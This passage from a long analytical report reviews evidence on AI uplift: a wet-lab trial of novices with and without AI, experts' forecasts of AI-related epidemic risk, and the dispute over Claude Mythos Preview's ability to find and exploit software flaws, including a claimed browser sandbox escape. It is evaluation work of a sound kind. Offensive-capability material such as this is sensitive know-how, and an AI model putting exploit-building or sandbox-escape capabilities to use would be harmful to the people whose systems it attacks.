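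Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a question to the AI, which makes the final totals even harder to interpret. The scientists say the pilot was too small for statistical conclusions.

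The pilot is more useful for what the scientists saw at the bench. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a written benchmark would be unlikely to catch. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave (2026)*, a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that written tests reward plausible instructions, while laboratory work exposes even slight mismatches between instructions and equipment.

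### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the low success rates in the Active Site trial as a sign that laboratory skill was the obstacle, and the original data on DNA assembly seemed to support them. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the task. The researchers recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly, but only 12 ended up with the right product. On those figures, nearly four in five of the people with the right materials failed during the lab work.

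In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. On their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier figures.

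Choosing the pieces was a purely computational step, so a language model should have been good at it. But the models frequently gave wrong advice, and novices were poorly equipped to notice. The original paper had already reported that the models often produced incorrect sequences and suggested unsuitable materials. The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many people had failed before their laboratory skill was tested.

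The 29 people who settled on a workable approach may also have been better at bench work than the other 31, who might have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with a workable approach. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that the rate "could be as high as 41%". Their count covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether people without AI, who did slightly better on this task, chose the wrong pieces less often or were better at the bench.

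Suppose, generously, that all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and that 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would then have assembled the DNA correctly, roughly twice as many as did. The effect on the main result would still have been limited, because only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus. Even perfect advice on DNA assembly could not have raised completion of all three core tasks above 18%, which is below the 22% that the trial could reliably detect.

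### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Better models will help novices if they fail because of bad advice, but may help much less if they fail because they lack practice doing and observing lab work. This is why biosecurity specialists argue so much about tacit knowledge.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers a range of skills. SecureBio, where they work, places these skills on a spectrum. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure from start to finish without mistakes takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it, so a security policy that counts on inexperience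 is weaker than it looks. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms.

Most of those students had teachers, though, and a lone attacker presumably wouldn't. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. Within eight weeks, more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, a task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on skills passed on in person. This supports Jia and colleagues. But more than 80% of each group failed the other two core tasks, and the reanalysis explains only some of the failures on one of them.

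People on the other side of the dispute are often talking about more than technique. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from Georgetown University's journal of international affairs, argues that assessments of AI give too much weight to knowledge that can be written down and too little to tacit knowledge, fitting the stages of development together, and building an organisation that lasts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made a similar case from the history of state and terrorist weapons programmes, which she discusses in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

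The trial barely tests this argument. Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so success would not have shown that a novice could make a dangerous virus alone. But they had only 156 hours, while a determined person could spend years. Some of what looked like a lack of skill was the result of bad advice, which gives some support to Brent and McKelvey, who distrust this barrier, but the trial doesn't show that the rest of the barrier is imaginary.

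Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. People who used AI more heavily did not do measurably better with the cells, so it is unclear whether more practice with the tools would have made a difference.

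Automation could eventually make manual skills matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the machines. Turner notes that a user of such a laboratory needs less practical expertise, but that people built it, prepared its materials and dealt with some of its breakdowns. AutoDNA's experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work.

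### Two readings of one result

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others said only that the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough. The first reading is easily overstated as proof that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. The trial lacked the statistical power to detect a doubling of the odds reliably, and most of the secondary results leaned in AI's favour. A defensible claim is that the AI models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large advantage in completing these tasks within eight weeks. Even that surprised most of the people the Forecasting Research Institute had asked to predict the result.

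*BioTIER (2026)*, a paper on a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, summarizes the trial briefly and accurately. It reports that the trial found no statistically significant overall uplift, that high failure rates in both groups reduced its statistical power, and that there were signs of help on individual subtasks.

On the second reading, the trial is a snapshot, which is also Active Site's word for it. That description is accurate. The participants mainly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people assembling DNA. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which should matter most to novices.

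A repeat of the trial may well find substantial uplift now, but Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future studies "could find greater uplift". They tested the newer models' advice, which a novice would still have to carry out. Until someone runs a comparable bench trial with 2026 models, the claim that a repeat would find substantial uplift is a forecast. Every trial also tests models that will soon be out of date, so a person could dismiss any unwelcome result by calling it a "snapshot".

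### Trials are slower than model releases

Timing is still a problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants access to both, but Opus 4.1 arrived only about a week before the trial ended. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote about this for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He counts four new leading models released during the trial, and notes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the cost is comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark.

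Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. If a trial found a problem, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. He acknowledges that this works only if the company can partly undo its decision to release the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a trial that finishes six months later comes too late to prevent anything.

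The Los Alamos scientists reached a similar view of what is practical. They suggest running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those moments into tests for every new model. The reanalysis of the DNA task comes close to this, because it identified a specific decision that researchers could test later models on without another eight weeks in the laboratory. Companies are starting to run laboratory trials too. Reflection, whose trial of Beam involved only written plans, says it is in the early stages of running them for more capable models.

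### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics object that the trial studied novices rather than people with some scientific training. Several of the best-known biological attackers had such training. Aum Shinrikyo's programme included people with graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that an Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with partial training can ask better questions, recognise a wrong answer and use AI to fill a specific gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI this way to work in a subject they don't know. If so, AI will help trained people before it helps novices, and policymakers who wait for a trial to show that it helps novices will react late.

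The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many more of them. Suppose there are 1,000 untrained would-be attackers for every one with a doctorate in biology. Raising the novices' chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point would then add one expected success, the same as taking the expert from certain failure to certain success. But no affordable trial could detect a gain that small. So even someone who worries mainly about novices has a reason to study people with more training, whose success rates are high enough for a trial to detect a difference.

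No published controlled trial has measured how much AI helps experienced biologists at the bench. Experts are harder to recruit than beginners and differ far more from one another. They include both postdoctoral researchers with three years of practice and professors with twenty, and a small trial could easily end up with most of the professors in one group. Researchers could instead have each person do two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's results. Success is also harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and Righetti adds that studies of dual-use research need closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

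## What experts predicted before the results were known

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people who did not yet know the results of the Active Site trial to predict how many of the trial's novices would succeed. Most expected AI to help much more than it did. In an earlier survey by the institute, a panel underestimated AI's performance on a written virology test, predicting that AI would need years to reach a level that it reached within months.

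Forecasts like these are the clearest test of how accurately informed people judge what AI can do, because they are specific enough to be wrong and are recorded before the results are known. A forecast that 27% of a group will complete certain tasks by a certain date can be checked, whereas a claim that chatbots "could soon" help terrorists can be defended almost whatever happens. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. A record of scored predictions might have shown which analysts to believe when their credentials could not.

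The simplest score for a yes-or-no prediction is the squared error, (*p − o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 90% has an error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, which takes many predictions to establish. Neither biology survey has enough known outcomes for that, but a large error shared by most of a panel is still informative.

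### The virology test

For the first survey, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most respondents predicted that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

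So the typical respondent was wrong by at least five years about something that was almost true already. But the experts didn't necessarily underestimate AI in every respect. One of the thirteen possible capabilities in the survey was AI enabling people without training to make live influenza virus, which no study has shown.

The experts also estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first without any assumption and then for particular scenarios.

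| Scenario | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If an epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. The safeguards in the last row are protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) and a legal duty for companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. The experts also assumed the most advanced models would be proprietary, so nobody could download them and remove the protections. In their forecasts, these measures together removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. But developers have since released open-weight models that outscore individual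 virologists on the same test, so the 0.4% forecast applies to a world with stronger protections than today's.

In the second and third rows, the median estimate was slightly lower for an AI that helps half of all non-experts make a live virus than for one that answers difficult test questions. This is surprising because the first ability should be more alarming, but the gap is small enough to be noise. The similar estimates suggest that the experts saw the test score as about as strong a sign of practical danger as the practical ability itself.

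It would also be a mistake to conclude that the experts now put the risk at 1.5% because AI has passed the test. On their own numbers this seems to follow. If *q* is the probability that AI would pass by early 2026, the date the scenario specified, and *r* is the risk if it didn't, a consistent forecaster's overall estimate is:

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can be at most 20%. Learning that AI had passed should therefore have raised such a forecaster's estimate fivefold. But the institute's second panel, surveyed after o3's result, also gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though its broader definition included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This suggests that people react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to one that has happened, though it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panels differed.

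The experts' 1.5% may also include risk from other AI improvements, since AI would probably be improving quickly in general if it passed the test early. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk that the capability itself would cause.

### The laboratory trial

In the second panel, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks in the Active Site trial.

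| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers also overestimated success, and the rates they planned for were further from the actual results than the panel's forecasts were.

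The panel's main error was overestimating how much AI would help novices. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 14%, so the forecast of 12% could have been right. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. The forecast of 27% is too far outside that range to be explained by chance in a small trial, and the superforecasters' 16% is outside it too.

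*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cites research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so overestimating may not be a mistake specific to AI. People asked to predict how a trial of a new tool will turn out may assume that the tool has an effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, "despite deep technical knowledge of wet lab work". The differences between groups are less certain than this ranking suggests. The gap between virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's had a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The superforecasters' forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts' for either group (p = 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without). The institute also redrew its sample at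 random many times, and the three groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of the redraws. It calls the ordering "robust", but that word is too strong, since the order may have changed in nearly a quarter of the redraws. The institute also warns against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy comparison.

The virologists also look better if judged only on how much they expected AI to help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the chance. The virologists' largest error was expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn.

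### After the results

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose trial predictions had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Such a modest change seems reasonable even after a surprising result, because the trial tested only one way AI might raise the risk and had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. The forecasters did make a larger cut to their estimates of whether novices could carry out a complete virus-making procedure than to their estimates of outbreak risk.

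They had also estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models and gave a different result. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the first panel gave for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. So the two panels broadly agreed on how much risk widespread laboratory ability would bring, but they misjudged how near AI was to particular abilities.

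The median forecast for an actual repeat of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a spread of about one person in a group of 77. They probably agreed this closely in large part because they had just seen the 2025 result. The 2026 forecast may also be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice on assembling DNA. Nobody has repeated the trial, so the forecast is untested.

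### Errors in opposite directions

Informed people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Expecting more from AI across the board after the first survey would have made the 27% forecast for the trial even less accurate. Discounting every warning now because AI helped less in the trial than predicted would risk repeating the first panel's mistake about test scores.

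The two errors may be connected. By the time the second panel answered, AI had outscored virologists on written questions, and some forecasters may have assumed that a beginner could put that knowledge to use. This is only a guess, because the institute's published summary doesn't show how the forecasters reasoned.

There is much more evidence for the first error than for the second. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of general AI forecasts, including his own. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had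 reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd scored the forecasts before many of their deadlines had passed, which biases the count toward forecasts that were too low. Those can be marked wrong as soon as AI exceeds them, but a forecast that is too high can't be marked wrong until its deadline. For example, his own prediction that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The first biology survey has the same problem, because only the capabilities that arrived early can be scored so far. But early scoring can't explain a gap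 as wide as 94% versus 32%.

Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far. As in biology, forecasts were more accurate, or too high, where the outcome depended on people using the technology. Revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than most expected.

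Superforecasters, who came closest on the laboratory trial, were among the least accurate on AI progress in Todd's scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same in the institute's 2022 tournament. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected too much progress on green technology, but superforecasters were closer. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

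Superforecasters may expect less change than specialists do, which would explain all of these results. That tendency would make their forecasts more accurate when change is slow and less accurate when it is fast. If so, their more accurate forecasts of the trial are weak evidence that they understand AI and biology better. Over the whole tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Risk estimates that nobody can score

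The estimates of epidemic risk are the most likely to reach the public and the hardest to check. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, they give probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5% that no epidemic will happen in 2028, so a year without one would barely favour either estimate. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by only five to one.

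Forecasters also disagreed widely. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or below and another quarter at 1% or above, a 200-fold range around a median of 0.3%. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but forecasters had by then seen the trial result and one another's answers, so some of the new agreement may be conformity. The second survey also counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, so its 0.3% is not an estimate of misuse alone.

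In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so picking out the forecasters with the best records does not solve the problem of whose long-term forecasts to trust. The experts' estimates do show which developments they consider dangerous and which defences they think would work. But a headline saying that AI "has made a pandemic five times more likely" would present a conditional judgement by 46 people as a measurement.

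## Tests of hacking ability and the dispute over Claude Mythos

Hacking is easier to test than biology. Researchers can let an AI model attack a copy of a program or network and have a computer check whether the attack worked, so they don't need harmless stand-in tasks or experts to grade a plan. Public claims have still both overstated and understated AI's hacking ability. One example is the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but kept from the public because it was so good at breaking into software.

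### How researchers measure hacking ability

An attack on software usually needs a vulnerability (a flaw that weakens a program's security) and an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw). A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and bad at writing exploits, so researchers need to test both skills.

| Type of test | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
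| Puzzles ("capture the flag") | Breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text | Long attacks with many steps, and doubt about whether there is a flaw to find |
| Exploit benchmarks | Turns a known flaw in real software into a working attack | Finding the flaw, and often some of the software's defences |
| Cyber ranges | Takes over a simulated network step by step | Getting into the network, and active defenders |
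| Searches of real software | Looks for flaws that nobody has reported | A known total to score against |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain first. AISI also acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that nobody defends these networks and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

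The meaning of a success rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a 30% success rate, ten attempts give a 97% chance. A 30% rate would be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but on a well-defended network the first failure might alert someone. Organisations also count attempts differently. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that AISI reports average results for single attempts, whereas OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts works.

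Scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

A big advantage of having models search real software is that they can't have memorised flaws nobody had published. But nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so researchers can report only how many they found, and that number usually rises with the money they spend on searching.

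### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and warned of severe consequences if attackers got such a model before defenders had fixed their software. It therefore set up a programme, also called Project Glasswing, that gave access only to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, along with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

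*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post, compares the model with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Firefox's developers had then fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The post also describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This anecdote is the closest the announcement came to a claim about uplift, but it has no comparison group and no count of failures.

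The "thousands" of serious flaws were partly a projection. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues stated that the larger figure assumed the remaining reports would hold up equally well. Anthropic's main announcement gave the figure without stating that assumption. Outsiders could check very little, because developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers.

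Some commentators claimed much more than Anthropic had shown. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if the model became widely available, the ability to hack any major infrastructure system would be "available to every criminal actor, terrorist organization and country, no matter how small". Anthropic had shown that the model could attack particular programs, but not that an untrained person could use it to take down a defended power grid.

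### The missing sandbox

Gary Marcus, who had earlier criticised OpenAI's analysis of its biology trial, responded within a day or so in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had made the model's job easier by switching off "sandboxing". A browser's sandbox confines a web page's code so that a flaw in one part of the browser doesn't expose the whole computer.

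Marcus was right that a successful exploit in the Firefox test would not by itself have taken over a user's computer, as Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote. The comparison between the two models is still informative, because both had the same easier task.

Retellings soon left out this condition. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a write-up in which Rob Wiblin said that Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug into a way to do "something really bad" 1% of the time, and Mythos 72% of the time. The essay calls this "selective and misleading", which seems fair, because doing something really bad would also have required getting past the sandbox.

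Carlini and colleagues claimed that Mythos Preview had written one browser attack that escaped the sandbox. They published only a cryptographic fingerprint of their browser attacks, so readers in April could not check the claim. The fingerprint would let the researchers prove later that they had the attacks.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

The sceptics' most popular argument came from a single experiment by Aisle, a company that sells an AI security system. Aisle gave small, cheap models the flawed code behind some of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

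These models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview, which had searched entire programs. Aisle gave them the relevant piece of code and some context. Fort says the experiment does not show that cheap models could find and exploit such a flaw on their own.

After a reader asked, Aisle also tested whether the models could recognise that the FreeBSD code was safe once developers had fixed it. Aisle ran six models on the fixed code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time.

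False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed piece but also two-thirds of the sound ones. For every 1,000 pieces, it would raise 667 alarms, and only one would be correct. The two-thirds rate may be too pessimistic, because recently fixed code is probably harder to judge than ordinary code. But even if the model flagged only 1% of sound code, about one alarm in 11 would be correct.

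Headlines left most of this out. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went well beyond the evidence in the article, which leaves open the possibility that Mythos was better at building exploits. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, and Fort as if they had reached similar conclusions independently. All three were relying on Aisle's experiment, so Newport counted the same evidence three times. A reader pointed out part of the mistake in the comments.

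Schneier's view was more careful than Newport's summary suggests. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement "very much a PR play". But he added that the new models wrote effective exploits without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not its timing. He also said that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack, which Aisle's cheap models had not done.

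In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), he and David Lie raised a better objection, that Anthropic had published a "highlight reel" without saying how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Without that rate, nobody could tell how much skilled human work the model's discoveries required. They called for independent audits and for companies to publish overall performance figures.

### Was the score only incremental?

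Newport's other main argument was about CyberGym, a benchmark Anthropic had cited in its announcement. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called the 16.5-point gap "solid incremental progress" and suggested that Mythos might be a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Marcus also thought the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

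The same scores mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. When models are near the top of a scale, even a large improvement can add only a few points. Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the test's flaws allow. CyberGym tests whether a model can make a program crash, which is much easier than taking control of it.

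Two harder exploit benchmarks came out within weeks of the announcement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks on ExploitGym, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. ExploitBench uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model did so for any of them under the same conditions.

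A model merely tuned for older tests would probably not achieve these results. They are not fully independent, because Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. The ExploitGym runs had some standard defences switched off. ExploitBench left an internal browser barrier in place, which partly answers Marcus's objection, but a successful attack still gave control of roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer.

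### The British tests and two versions of one model

AISI's first evaluation, published in April, supported neither the alarm nor the dismissal. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

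Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, emphasised that the model "only" finished the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. But the attack would take a person 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. The lack of defenders in the test is a much better reason for doubt than the seven failures.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three. Ten attempts is a small sample. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones had not changed since April, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between April's three completions and May's six about 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

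But AISI had tested a different version of the model. Anthropic had used the name Mythos Preview for both an early internal version and the stronger one that Glasswing partners received on 7 April. As Epoch AI explains, some benchmark results came from the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. People who saw those results argued that Mythos was nothing special, since GPT-5.5 had gone on general release without a catastrophe, while people who saw the large lead in the April version's scores thought the sceptics were denying the obvious. Both groups had accurate figures, but for different versions. The shared name could also make the May results look like a month of rapid progress, although partners had been using the stronger version since the announcement.

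Epoch AI's June review compared models on about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit security flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview, the April version, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), roughly matching the score the trend predicted for November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

On exploits, the claim that Mythos was in line with the trend was wrong, and Anthropic's word "leap" was reasonable. Marcus was still right that it was not off the chart, because people could have expected a model seven months ahead of the trend to arrive within the year. The trend was already steep. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it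 put the doubling time at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because its suite had only six tasks that took people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### Finding flaws

The evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found no benchmark that was difficult enough and tested only the ability to find flaws, so it looked at public records. The number of serious flaws recorded in software from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought much more money and attention to the search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones if companies had spent as much on running them.

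In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The organisation and browser were the same, but the comparison again doesn't show whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because people and AI tools had already checked it thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could. However, curl still had other flaws to find. Axios' *Companies don't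 need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported at the end of June that Aisle had found six of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence supported a weaker claim, that nobody had shown a large advantage at the same cost. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's real advantage was raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

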